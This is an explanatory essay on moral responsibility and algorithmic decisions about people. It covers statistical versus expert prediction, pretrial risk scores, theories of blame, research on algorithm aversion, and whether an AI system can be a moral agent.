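# Moral Responsibility and Algorithmic Decisions: Why People Resist Letting Algorithms Judge Others

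## Algorithmic judgements about people, and what responsibility means

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that a fixed rule, a statistical model or an AI system makes or largely determines. American courts consult such systems when deciding whom to release before trial, banks use them to approve or refuse loans, and employers use them to sort job applications. Many people object, often even when the algorithm is at least as accurate as the expert it replaces, so inaccuracy cannot be their only concern. Part of the problem seems to be responsibility. A wrong decision about someone's liberty or livelihood seems to call for a person who can explain it and take the blame, and a formula seems unable to do either.

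### The formula and the expert

Evidence on the accuracy of algorithmic judgements about people predates computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. He checked 21 facts about each man, including his age, type of offence and previous offences, scored each fact 1 if it was favourable and 0 if not, and added up the scores. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that prison psychiatrists were about as good as Burgess's tally at predicting which men would succeed on parole but much worse at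 predicting which would fail, and that they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

Paul Meehl, the second author of that paper and a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, had made this comparison famous with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Clinical prediction is a forecast that an expert makes by weighing the facts in their head. Statistical prediction, also called actuarial or mechanical prediction, combines recorded facts according to a formula. Both methods can use the same facts. Even a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn can go into a formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the methods. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts, and a later correction turned that exception into a tie.

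The standard summary of the later research is a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) that William Grove and four colleagues published in 2000. It covers 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violation and business failure. According to Recht, the formula was clearly more accurate in 46 per cent of the comparisons, the two methods were about equal in 48 per cent, and the experts were clearly more accurate in just under 6 per cent. In an earlier count of the same studies, Grove and Meehl found that the formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two methods were about equal in 64, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 8. By "clearly" they meant a gap about as wide as the one between 50 and 60 per cent correct. The eight studies that favoured the experts had no field or profession in common. In most of the studies the experts had all the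 information used in the formula and more, and neither long experience nor professional training helped them much. In a second meta-analysis, which Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published in 2006, the formula did better on 52 per cent of 48 predictions and the expert did better on 10 per cent.

These figures count wins, and the typical win was small. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* puts the average advantage in one broad survey of the literature at about an eighth of a standard deviation. A formula can also beat the expert and still predict badly. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a follow-up of prisoners whom Pennsylvania considered for parole in 1977 and 1978. Interviewers had rated each prisoner's prospects and risk of future crime. None of the ratings predicted any of the outcomes over the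 next year. The highest correlation was .06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula using three facts (type of offence, number of convictions, and breaches of prison rules in the past year) reached .22, which still accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in parolees' outcomes. The follow-up also did not test the interviewers' judgement about the 15 per cent of prisoners whom the board did not release.

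Recht argues that a crude tally's success is close to inevitable once both sides accept the rules of the contest. Suppose 100 people have exactly the same recorded facts, and 30 of them will go on to commit a crime. A forecaster who has only those facts must give all 100 the same probability, *p*. If the penalty for each forecast is the square of its error, the average penalty is 0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*², which is smallest when *p* is 0.3, the group's own rate. A different penalty may favour a different forecast, but the best one still depends only on the group's rate and the choice of penalty. An expert with the same facts can at best match it. Nobody knows the future rate, so the formula uses the past one, which works as long as the new people resemble the old.

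The argument holds when a question has a short list of possible answers, a machine can read the facts, and the score is an average over many cases. Recht stresses the averaging, because the person being judged has more reason to care about their own case than about the average.

Experts usually reply that they can spot the exceptions. Meehl's example was a professor who, according to the formula, will very probably go to the cinema on Friday, but who has just broken a leg. Grove and Meehl argue that if experts were right more often than not when they overruled the formula, they would be more accurate than it overall, because the two score the same whenever their predictions match. Experts are not more accurate overall. Grove and Meehl concede that some of the exceptions experts make may be good ones, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tried to separate these from the bad ones.

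### Seventy years of reluctance

None of this has persuaded the professions. Navandi, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, asked 585 clinicians, most of them in Britain, the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands, how they combine what they learn about a patient. Eighty per cent said they rely on clinical experience and 11 per cent on a statistical method. The clinicians were online volunteers, and some may have no suitable formula available, so the figures are better evidence of what clinicians do than of hostility to statistical methods. But Mellers, Lu and McCoy review both the old debate and the newer research on algorithms, and find that resistance is still widespread.

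Grove and Meehl offered six explanations: fear of losing one's job, professional pride, attachment to theories, a mistaken sense that formulas dehumanise people, a general dislike of being outdone by computers, and poor scientific education, which they thought the most important. They also answered 17 objections they had heard from practitioners, ranging from cost to the uniqueness of each patient. Neither list includes the question of who is responsible when a forecast is wrong. That omission may be understandable in psychologists defending a method, but the question may be the first one asked by a prisoner kept in jail because of the formula, or by the victim of a man released partly because of it.

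### Scores, advice and decisions

A points-based rule can be simple enough to work out by hand. The Public Safety Assessment, which some American courts use for people awaiting trial, draws on nine facts about a person and produces two scores and a "violence flag", a warning that the person is more likely than others to face arrest for a violent offence if released. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the points behind the flag:

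| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| The current offence is violent | 2 |
| The current offence is violent and the person is 20 or younger | 1 more |
| Another charge was pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Earlier convictions for violence | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |

A score of four or more points raises the flag. A 19-year-old with no convictions who is arrested for assault while another charge is pending gets two points for the assault, one for his age and one for the pending charge, so he is flagged. A 21-year-old with the same record gets three points and is not flagged. The table doesn't include what led to the assault or whether the young man has since found work.

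This rule is advisory, and the Arnold Foundation's handout for defendants, *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, tells them that a judge always makes the final decision. Other rules are used to make decisions directly. In the 1970s the psychology department at the University of Oregon began to screen applicants for graduate study with a formula based on grades and test scores. In an earlier test, the formula could have ruled out 55 per cent of the applicants the admissions committee later rejected, without excluding anyone the committee accepted. Before relying on it, Robyn Dawes slipped some low scorers with special strengths back into the committee's pile. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants high enough to have a chance. The department told people in advance what score they would need, but Dawes and colleagues recall that there were still cries of "dehumanization".

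In practice, advice can be hard to separate from decisions. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, explains that courts adopting the Public Safety Assessment must first write a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release. The judge therefore receives a suggested answer along with the score. Advisers can also have great power without formal authority. In the Pennsylvania study, the parole board made the final decision in 743 cases and departed from the interviewer's recommendation in one. The interviewer was human, but a formula in the same position would have determined nearly every outcome.

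It also matters whose fate is at stake. Grove and Meehl answer the complaint that statistics ignore the individual by imagining a physician who recommends a risky operation but refuses to discuss success rates because every patient is unique. Nobody would accept that, and the reply is a good one as a point about evidence. But the patient wants the odds in order to make her own choice, and she can accept a risk on her own behalf. When a prisoner is up for parole, other people use his odds to decide what happens to him, and he has no say in whether they use them. If they release him by mistake, the harm falls on a stranger who had no say either. So a person can consistently welcome a formula for their own medical decisions and object when a court applies one to somebody else.

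### What makes someone responsible

People use the word "responsible" in several senses. A lawyer's responsibilities to a client are duties that come with the job. A storm can be responsible for a flood, which means only that the storm caused it. Moral responsibility is a third sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person as morally responsible if she bears the right relation to her own actions, and to their consequences, to be properly held accountable for them.

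Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), each is necessary for praise or blame, and together they are sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over what she did. A driver whose brakes fail without warning does not meet it. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was bringing about. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle does not meet this condition, even though she was in full control of her actions. Most philosophers treat the two conditions as separate, though some count knowledge as part of control.

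Philosophers disagree about whether to blame someone who "should have known" she was acting wrongly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses whether she must actually have been aware of it, or whether it is enough that she was capable of seeing it. On the strict view, an official who signs off on risk scores for years without asking how often they are wrong escapes blame, at least for the errors themselves, but on the looser view she may deserve it.

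Being to blame is only one way of being on the hook for a harm. Three others are easy to confuse with it:

- A person has *answerability* for a decision when others can rightly ask her for the reasons behind it.
- She has *accountability* when some arrangement allows others to demand an explanation from her and to impose consequences.
- *Liability* is a legal duty to pay, or to undergo punishment, for a harm, and it can exist without any moral fault.

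Suppose a parole officer recommends a man's release, and three months later he attacks a stranger. She did her work well. She read the whole file, and nothing in it pointed to violence. She therefore meets the control condition but not the knowledge condition, and she is not to blame. She is still answerable, because she made the recommendation and the victim can fairly ask what she based it on. She is also accountable if her department can call her before a review panel with the power to suspend her. Liability may fall on someone else. If the law compensates victims of parolees out of public funds whether or not any official was careless, the state has to pay even though it has done nothing wrong.

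If the officer had never opened the file, and it contained a written threat against the person the man attacked, she would be to blame. But she would not be liable if the law gave parole officials immunity from lawsuits. If she had retired before the attack, the department might have no authority over her, so she would no longer be accountable either, though in both cases she would still owe the victim an answer.

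If a points rule replaces the officer, liability is the easiest of the three to keep, since a legislature can order the state to pay exactly as before. Accountability can also remain if a panel has the power to question the agency that adopted the rule. Answerability is harder to keep. Someone can read out the man's points, and can perhaps explain why each fact counts as much as it does, but nobody considered the man himself and concluded that he was safe to release.

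### Three accounts of blame

Accounts differ on what the victim is doing when she blames the officer. On the simplest account, blame is a judgement of fault. The victim judges that the officer did wrong, that the wrong was the officer's own, and that it counts against the officer. She can make that judgement silently, and she can make it about someone long dead. She can also find fault with a formula, but only as she would with a thermometer that reads two degrees too high.

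The British philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that this left out what matters most. In "Freedom and Resentment", a lecture from 1962, he tied responsibility to the feelings with which people respond to the good or ill will that others show them. Resentment is what I feel when someone treats me with malice or indifference, and indignation is what I feel when the victim is someone else. Excuses work by changing what an action reveals about the person who did it. If the officer couldn't have known what would happen, her action doesn't show that she disregarded the victim's safety. People also tend to suspend resentment altogether toward some others, such as very small children, whom they see as needing care or management. If Strawson is right, the proper target of anger at the careless officer is her disregard for other people, whereas a table of points has no attitude toward people at all.

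A third group of philosophers think of blame as part of a conversation, in which the person blaming demands that the other justify what she did, offer an excuse, or admit the wrong and apologise. This kind of blame fails when the other party cannot understand the demand or respond to it. The philosopher Trystan Goetze gives an example in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. When a bank's adviser turns someone down for a loan, the applicant can ask for the reasons, dispute them, and complain to a supervisor. With an automated system, the applicant may get no reasons, may not know where to complain, and would gain nothing by blaming the computer.

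What counts as a remedy depends on which account of blame we accept. If blame is a judgement of fault, a company that tested its system carelessly can be the wrongdoer who seemed to be missing. But if blame is a demand for a reply, a company that pays compensation promptly without explaining what happened has still failed the person it harmed.

### An old slide and its missing premises

The popular version of the objection is a text, widely shared online as an image, which says that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's own website, attributes the words to a 1979 IBM training manual, but the evidence for that is thin. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a tweet of February 2017. The person who posted it said that the page came from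 an internal training course and later reported that a flood had destroyed the original. IBM's archivist searched for it several times and found nothing.

The line is an argument with missing premises. Its conclusion follows only if whatever makes a decision must itself be accountable for it, or if no human can be accountable for a decision that a computer makes. Someone who rejects both premises can let the computer decide and hold its owner to account. The ban covers deciding but not advising, so it would allow the Public Safety Assessment, at least on paper. It also applies however accurate the computer is, even if it is right 99 times in 100. Goetze defends this disregard for accuracy on the grounds that even the most accurate system can make errors, and someone needs to be accountable for them.

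A manager who quotes the IBM line may be giving her real reason for resisting an algorithm, or she may be worried about her job and using the line as a more respectable reason. Experiments can help tell which, for example by changing who is accountable for a decision and seeing whether people object less. The results would help explain the resistance but wouldn't show whether it is justified. Grove and Meehl kept these questions separate by answering their opponents' objections on the merits before speculating about the psychology behind them. Concern about responsibility could be a good reason to keep a human judge even if it motivates hardly anyone. It could also be widespread but mistaken, for example if it rests on the belief that no one ever has to answer for what a computer does.

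## How much people resist algorithmic decisions, and when

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human judge over an algorithm that performs as well or better. A patient who prefers a good doctor to a bad program is being sensible, and one who doesn't know how good the program is may just be guessing that the doctor is better. To demonstrate aversion in the strict sense, researchers have to establish how well both perform, make sure people know it, and show that people still favour the human when everything else is the same.

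Many studies don't tell participants how accurate the person or the algorithm is. Researchers describe a decision, tell half the participants that a person made it and the other half that an algorithm did, and compare the ratings. Lower ratings for the algorithm show that people prefer humans when they don't know how accurate each one is, but not what they would prefer if they knew that the algorithm made fewer mistakes.

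### The experiments behind the name

The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five experiments, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They read eight facts, including test scores and work experience, about each of a series of past MBA students and forecast how well the student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

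The experimenters randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned how far off they were. Another watched the model make 15, a third saw both sets of results, and the last saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. The bonus paid a dollar for each forecast, out of ten, that came within five percentiles of the true value.

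People who had seen the model make forecasts were far less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. The result held when people chose between the model and another participant, and in a different task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

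Participants who hadn't seen the model's results had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster. Seeing the model make errors reduced confidence in it in all four experiments that tested for this, whereas seeing a person make larger errors clearly reduced confidence in the person in only one. The original finding is therefore mainly about how people react to mistakes, and it doesn't show how they feel about an algorithm they have never seen fail.

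Dietvorst and colleagues call avoiding the model an error, and in their experiments it was, because participants were paid for accuracy and the model was more accurate. The forecasts could not affect the students' futures, since the students had already graduated. Someone who wants a human judge at a bail hearing may care about more than accuracy, so the same preference isn't necessarily a mistake there.

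Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite preference in *Algorithm appreciation*. They also noted that people already rely heavily on algorithms for advice about things like travel and dating, which is hard to reconcile with a general distrust of algorithms.

### Pooling the evidence

Two teams tried to settle the matter in 2025 with meta-analyses. Both measured preferences with Cohen's *d*, the average response to the AI minus the average response to the human, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual responses). A negative *d* means people favoured the human.

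Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, combined 442 such comparisons from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. Their theory is that people ask two things about a task: whether AI is more capable than humans at it, and whether it calls for personal treatment. Coders rated the 93 kinds of decision in the studies on both counts. With eight outliers removed, Qin and colleagues found these averages:

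| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People favoured AI only when it seemed more capable than humans and the task seemed impersonal. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives forecasting a product's sales as an example. For diagnosing skin cancer, it says, people want a human even though AI does at least as well. The sizes of the averages depend on the method. When the team divided the tasks at the median ratings, the positive average fell to 0.20 and the average for impersonal tasks at which AI seems less capable went to −0.70, but all the averages kept the same signs.

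Most of the negative results in the table are not algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because people who think a human would do the job better have an ordinary reason to choose the human. The upper right-hand cell comes closest to the definition, but it contains only 27 of the comparisons, from about 3,400 people. Also, coders rated the algorithms' capability rather than the people whose preferences the studies measured, and the two groups may disagree. MIT Sloan notes that a recruiter may see sorting CVs as impersonal, while applicants see it as very personal.

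Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 comparisons from 76,142 participants and found an average *d* of −0.21, a small effect by the usual standards. Suppose two groups rate the same decision on a seven-point scale, one believing that a person made it and the other that an AI did, and the standard deviation is 1.5 points. The group that believed an AI made the decision would then rate it about a third of a point lower on average. If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who believed a person made the decision would give the higher rating about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no preference.

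It is also a very uneven one. In *Descriptive Statistics*, the team's online file of results, the range in which the true effect of a new study would probably fall runs from −1.20 to +0.78. If true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that the team estimated, about a third of them favour the AI. Some of the variation follows a pattern:

| Comparisons | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| Published 2015–2019 | −0.42 |
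| Published from 2020 on | −0.12 |
| Business operations and management | −0.12 |
| Healthcare | −0.19 |
| Social welfare | −0.40 |
| Law and public safety | −0.45 |
| AI with limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| AI with extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI performs equally well | −0.23 |
| AI performs better | −0.11 |

Resistance has shrunk over time, fastest in people's judgements of AI's competence. In comparisons from 2020 on, those judgements no longer favoured humans (+0.02), but feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) still did. So people may now accept that a machine is good at a job and still not want it to do the job. Some of the decline could be because researchers changed the kinds of AI and the tasks they ask about. The newest studies in the sample date from 2023, so the figures don't cover how people respond to the much more capable systems of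 2026.

The figures for law and social welfare are the most relevant to judgements about other people. They are about twice the overall average, though they come from only 28 and 15 comparisons respectively. People barely object to an AI with limited autonomy, which leaves most of the work to a human, but they object more to one with extensive autonomy. This is roughly the same as the line between advising and deciding in the supposed IBM manual.

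The last three rows divide the comparisons by how well the AI performed relative to the human. When the two were equally good, people still preferred the human, which is algorithm aversion as defined. When the AI was better, the remaining preference for the human was too small to distinguish from zero. But 275 of the 440 comparisons gave no clear indication of relative performance, so the headline figure of −0.21 reflects both aversion and people's guesses about who is more accurate.

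The two meta-analyses also disagree about robots. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), Qin and colleagues found people more favourable to physical robots than to intangible algorithms. Zehnle and colleagues found robots the least popular form of AI by a wide margin (−0.83). The Zehnle figure comes from 13 comparisons, and the teams drew on different sets of studies, so neither result is a firm basis for conclusions.

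### Decisions about other people

Most of the pooled studies concern consumers or workers, and many are about advice that people are free to ignore. Three newer sets of experiments deal with decisions that one party makes about another.

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, had about 9,000 Americans choose between hypothetical decision-makers. Some respondents chose who should decide whether defendants are jailed before trial, and others chose who should decide whether applicants get bank loans. For each decision-maker, respondents saw a crime rate (or a loan default rate) and two false positive rates, the percentages of white and of minority people wrongly jailed or refused a loan. The researchers drew these figures at random from the same ranges for humans and algorithms, so neither had an advantage overall.

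About 3,000 of the respondents had to choose between a human and an algorithm each time. In the pretrial case they chose the human about 54 per cent of the time and the algorithm 46 per cent, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. For loans the gap was 4.3 points. An algorithm could close the pretrial gap if its crime rate were eight points lower than the human's. Respondents were therefore willing to accept substantially more crime to have a human judge, but they did not reject algorithms outright.

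The average also includes two groups with opposite preferences. About a third of the respondents in the pretrial case believed that algorithms are both fairer and better at keeping crime down in the real world, and they chose the algorithm 56 per cent of the time. The 40 per cent who believed the same of humans chose the human 63 per cent of the time. The preference for humans was nearly three times as large among Republicans as among Democrats. These splits make the result harder to interpret, because respondents who think human judges are better may not have believed the figures they were shown. If so, their choice reflects doubt about accuracy more than a dislike of algorithms as such.

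Unlike those respondents, the participants in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) were subject to the decisions themselves, with real money at stake. Nearly all of them were students in Hamburg, and they earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle. The experimenters then put them in pairs and let each participant choose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's earnings. The person was a stranger with no stake in the result, whose only instruction was to make a fair decision. The algorithm imitated the answers of 506 people whom the researchers had asked what a fair division would be. If 76 per cent of them would have left the tokens from the counting task where they were, the algorithm did so with a probability of 76 per cent.

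Participants chose the algorithm over a human 63 per cent of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to want a machine mainly when a human might be biased, so in some sessions they told everyone, including the human decision-maker, which of two paintings each person preferred. Even a trivial shared taste can lead people to favour their own group. Revealing these preferences made no difference to the choice, and 64 per cent still picked the algorithm.

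Yet when participants saw the results, they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than algorithmic ones on a seven-point scale, for both fairness and satisfaction, once the researchers controlled for how the money was divided. In a second analysis, which included people who had been given no choice of decision-maker, the gap was smaller, and for fairness it was not statistically significant. Divisions that matched no recognisable principle of fairness had a much larger effect, lowering fairness ratings by 1.4 points whether a human or an algorithm had decided.

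Participants may have favored the algorithm partly because it pooled the views of several hundred people, while the alternative relied on one unknown person. The pooling may have mattered more to them than the automation. The stakes were also low, since average earnings were under nine euros and the worst outcome was a somewhat unfair split. A defendant facing prison could reasonably feel differently about being judged by an algorithm.

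Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, came closer to that situation. In Japan, citizens and professional judges decide some sentences together, and the researchers asked Japanese adults to imagine taking part in a murder trial. In the first experiment, some read about a woman who had killed her violent husband, and others about a woman who had killed her chronically ill husband because she was fed up with him. Participants also saw opposing recommendations from an experienced judge and an AI trained on past cases. For half of them, the judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence, and for the other half it was the reverse. Participants then rated their own view from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

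People's answers did not detectably depend on which adviser had recommended what. They averaged 3.4 for the abused wife and 5.2 in the other case. If people trusted the human more, their answers should have moved toward whatever the judge recommended, especially in the case that called for sympathy. A second experiment, about a man who had killed his mother, also found no detectable difference.

This is evidence against a strong preference for the judge, but it doesn't show that people trusted the AI. The results would have been the same if participants had ignored both advisers and gone by the facts of the case. Participants also made the decision themselves, and the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues found that people minded AI least when it gave advice. The researchers left about half of the participants out of the main analysis because they failed at least one question checking that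 they had read the case. In earlier experiments that Watamura and colleagues review, people read about either a human or a robot judge, and those who read about the human rated the procedure as fairer in bail and sentencing decisions, so it remains unclear whether people prefer a human judge.

### Explanations that do not involve responsibility

People may want a human judge because they want someone to blame. None of the experimenters in the previous section tested this by varying who would have to answer for a bad decision, and several other explanations fit parts of the evidence.

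Dietvorst and colleagues favour the explanation that people forgive algorithms less readily than humans for making mistakes. This fits their own results well, but it fits the other studies less well. Bansak and Paulson's respondents saw error rates for both humans and algorithms, and gave them much the same weight in either case. Chugunova and Luhan's participants judged inconsistent decisions no more harshly when an algorithm made them than when a human did. People may be less forgiving of an algorithm when they see its mistakes one at a time, as in a newspaper story about a released prisoner, than when they see them as a percentage.

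People may also want to control the decision themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues noticed that participants were more willing to bet on the model over another person than over themselves, although they made this comparison across separate experiments. A wish for control could help explain why doctors or parole officers hold on to their own judgement, but it can't explain why a member of the public prefers a judge they don't know to an algorithm.

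A belief in special human expertise explains that case better. Zehnle and colleagues found that people clearly preferred a human to the AI when the human was an expert (−0.27), but not when the human was a layperson (+0.01). If people simply disliked machines, they should have preferred the layperson too. Participants in Dietvorst's experiments rated the human as better than the model at learning from mistakes and finding overlooked candidates. Many people also don't know why a simple formula can match an expert, so they value the expert's supposed extra insight more than the record justifies. This kind of resistance should weaken as people learn how algorithms perform, and the decline since 2020 is consistent with that.

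People may also prefer human judges because they think they understand them better than they do. Observers can't inspect a judge's mind any more than they can inspect a complex algorithm, but they seem to find the judge less mysterious. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) argues that this is an illusion, which arises because we project our sense of how we would decide onto other people more readily than onto machines. The illusion could explain why people prefer the judge when given only vague descriptions of a "judge" and an "algorithm". It may also explain why making algorithms more transparent doesn't obviously help, since more information about the machine wouldn't correct false confidence about humans. In the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, resistance was the same whether or not the AI came with an explanation, although only 13 comparisons included one.

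Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022), in *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on any mistake. In experiments with real money, they found that people preferred a human who was free to depart from principles of fairness over an algorithm that applied them rigidly. Their second study indicated that people were attracted by this freedom rather than by the presence of a human as such. This fits complaints about fixed cut-offs like the one used by the psychology department in Oregon, where no special circumstance could raise an applicant's score.

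Their result seems to conflict with the popularity of Chugunova and Luhan's algorithm, but that algorithm didn't apply a single rule. It reproduced the variety of several hundred people's answers, and participants disliked it when the result followed no principle at all. Perhaps people want a decision-maker who can choose among defensible principles, as long as the final decision follows one of them. None of these experiments tested that idea directly, and the standard would be hard for a points table to meet.

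The remaining explanations are harder to separate from moral concerns. People want the personal treatment that Qin and colleagues found so important partly because they fear an algorithm will miss what is unique about someone. Bigman and Gray's experiments on machines and moral decisions suggest that some people may also have a direct moral objection to a machine judging a human being. That objection could persist however accurate the algorithm was shown to be, and it may include the thought that a machine can't be responsible for what it decides.

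### How far hypothetical answers can be trusted

Resistance is typically small, and in many settings it is absent or reversed. It is larger when a machine decides on its own in matters of law or welfare. At the average effect size there, a random person rating the human would give a higher mark than a random person rating the AI about 62 times in 100. Even in these areas, a majority of Bansak and Paulson's respondents would choose the algorithm if it helped prevent enough crime. These results don't support the idea that the public generally refuses to let algorithms judge people.

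Most of the numbers, however, come from people reacting to short written descriptions. Only 21 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 comparisons come from field settings, and only 52 gave participants a real incentive. The team concludes that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but their separate comparisons for incentives and field settings support this only weakly. The average was −0.16 with incentives and −0.22 without, but −0.25 in the field and −0.21 elsewhere, and neither difference was statistically significant. Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to AI in their attitudes than in their behaviour, which suggests that surveys may instead understate aversion. It would therefore be rash to adjust the survey figures up or down.

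The way researchers ask the question can also change the answer. When Bansak and Paulson asked people directly for their top priority in pretrial decisions, 26 per cent named racial fairness and 20 per cent a low false positive rate. Yet the same people gave fairness very little weight in their choices. They valued removing a gap of 20 percentage points between the two groups' false positive rates no more than lowering both rates by three points. Respondents would have had to work out the gap themselves, which may have made it easier to overlook, but the researchers found no sign that people who took longer over the survey gave it more weight. Chugunova and Luhan's participants were inconsistent in a different way. They chose the algorithm but then rated its decisions lower, so a study would have reported appreciation if it had measured only choices and aversion if it had measured only ratings.

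Surveys are stronger evidence when they are used to explain public opinion itself. In a 2020 referendum, Californians rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. Bansak and Paulson report that opponents had spent roughly ten million dollars on a campaign that presented the algorithms as discriminatory. The voters were also deciding the future of cash bail, so the result doesn't isolate their view of algorithms. But it shows that resistance can decide a policy after a campaign has given people a specific reason to object, even if most of them would express only a mild preference in a questionnaire.

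## Whether an algorithm can be a moral agent, and whether people think it can

A moral agent is a being that can understand moral reasons, act on them, and deserve blame for failing to. Most adults are moral agents, and toddlers and tornadoes are not. One objection to algorithmic judgement depends only on this distinction:

1. Only a moral agent should make moral decisions.
2. A moral agent must be able to grasp moral reasons, and perhaps also to feel.
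3. Algorithms can do neither.
4. Therefore, algorithms should not make moral decisions.

Like the line attributed to IBM, this argument from missing agency applies however accurate the algorithm is, and it rules out letting an algorithm decide, but not letting it advise. Its claim that algorithms lack moral agency is clearly true of a points table, which only adds up numbers. It is less obvious that no machine could ever grasp moral reasons, that grasping them takes feelings, or that every moral decision requires a moral agent.

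### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) argues that only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can be a moral agent. She adapts a philosophical thought experiment about zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to humans and behave exactly like them but have no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise, all without sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in a limited way, since they make some decisions that people used to make, without feeling anything.

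Suppose a moral zombie is standing on your foot, and it moves when you tell it that it is hurting you. Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, because it has never felt pain and so doesn't understand what is bad about it. Similarly, she argues that if a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, the person's aching arms are an instruction to the robot and not a reason. An agent doesn't need to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but only by drawing on their own experience of pain. A being that had never felt pain would have "values" only in the sense of a list with a number assigned to each item.

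Véliz also argues that instructions can never fully capture morality. A programmer might try to prevent suffering by telling a machine not to make anyone cry, and the machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but not for cases that nobody has thought of. But human judges also make mistakes in unfamiliar cases. If a machine handled those cases better than they did, the worry about errors would be a reason to prefer the machine.

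Her other, more practical concern is that if people start to blame algorithms, those who designed, bought and supervised them may escape blame and grow careless. That is a good reason not to treat algorithms as moral agents, but it doesn't show that they aren't moral agents. Blaming an AI system also need not excuse the company behind it, just as two people who plan a robbery together can each be fully to blame. Experiments can test whether people do excuse the company in practice.

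### Agency without feeling

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does rather than by how it feels. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, takes a similar approach to moral agency. In her account, a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, use moral concepts, respond to moral reasons, and understand why those reasons matter. She argues that a being could do each of these without having any experiences.

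None of the steps in responding to reasons seems to require feelings, though feelings often guide people through them. For example, someone choosing between two ways home might notice that the quicker one would injure a bystander, count this against it, and take the other. He would have chosen differently if the facts had been different. Semler makes the same point about pain. A being that has never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it affects what people do. This knowledge would be enough for the being to work out its obligations.

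Véliz's natural reply is that we understand other people's pain by extrapolating from our own, and a zombie has none to extrapolate from. Semler answers that understanding others depends less on our own experience than we suppose. We can see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without being able to imagine what its suffering is like, and someone who has sometimes been sad doesn't thereby understand depression. This answer is not decisive, because some experience of sadness could be necessary for understanding depression even if it isn't sufficient. Semler acknowledges that her claim is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She claims only to have shown that those who think feeling is necessary need to explain why.

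Whether an algorithm can be a moral agent may depend on what blame is. If blame is a judgement of fault, a machine that felt nothing but knew it was doing wrong could deserve it. On emotion-centred theories like Strawson's, it is harder to see how a being that cares about nothing could deserve blame. Semler concedes that her argument will not convince people who hold such theories.

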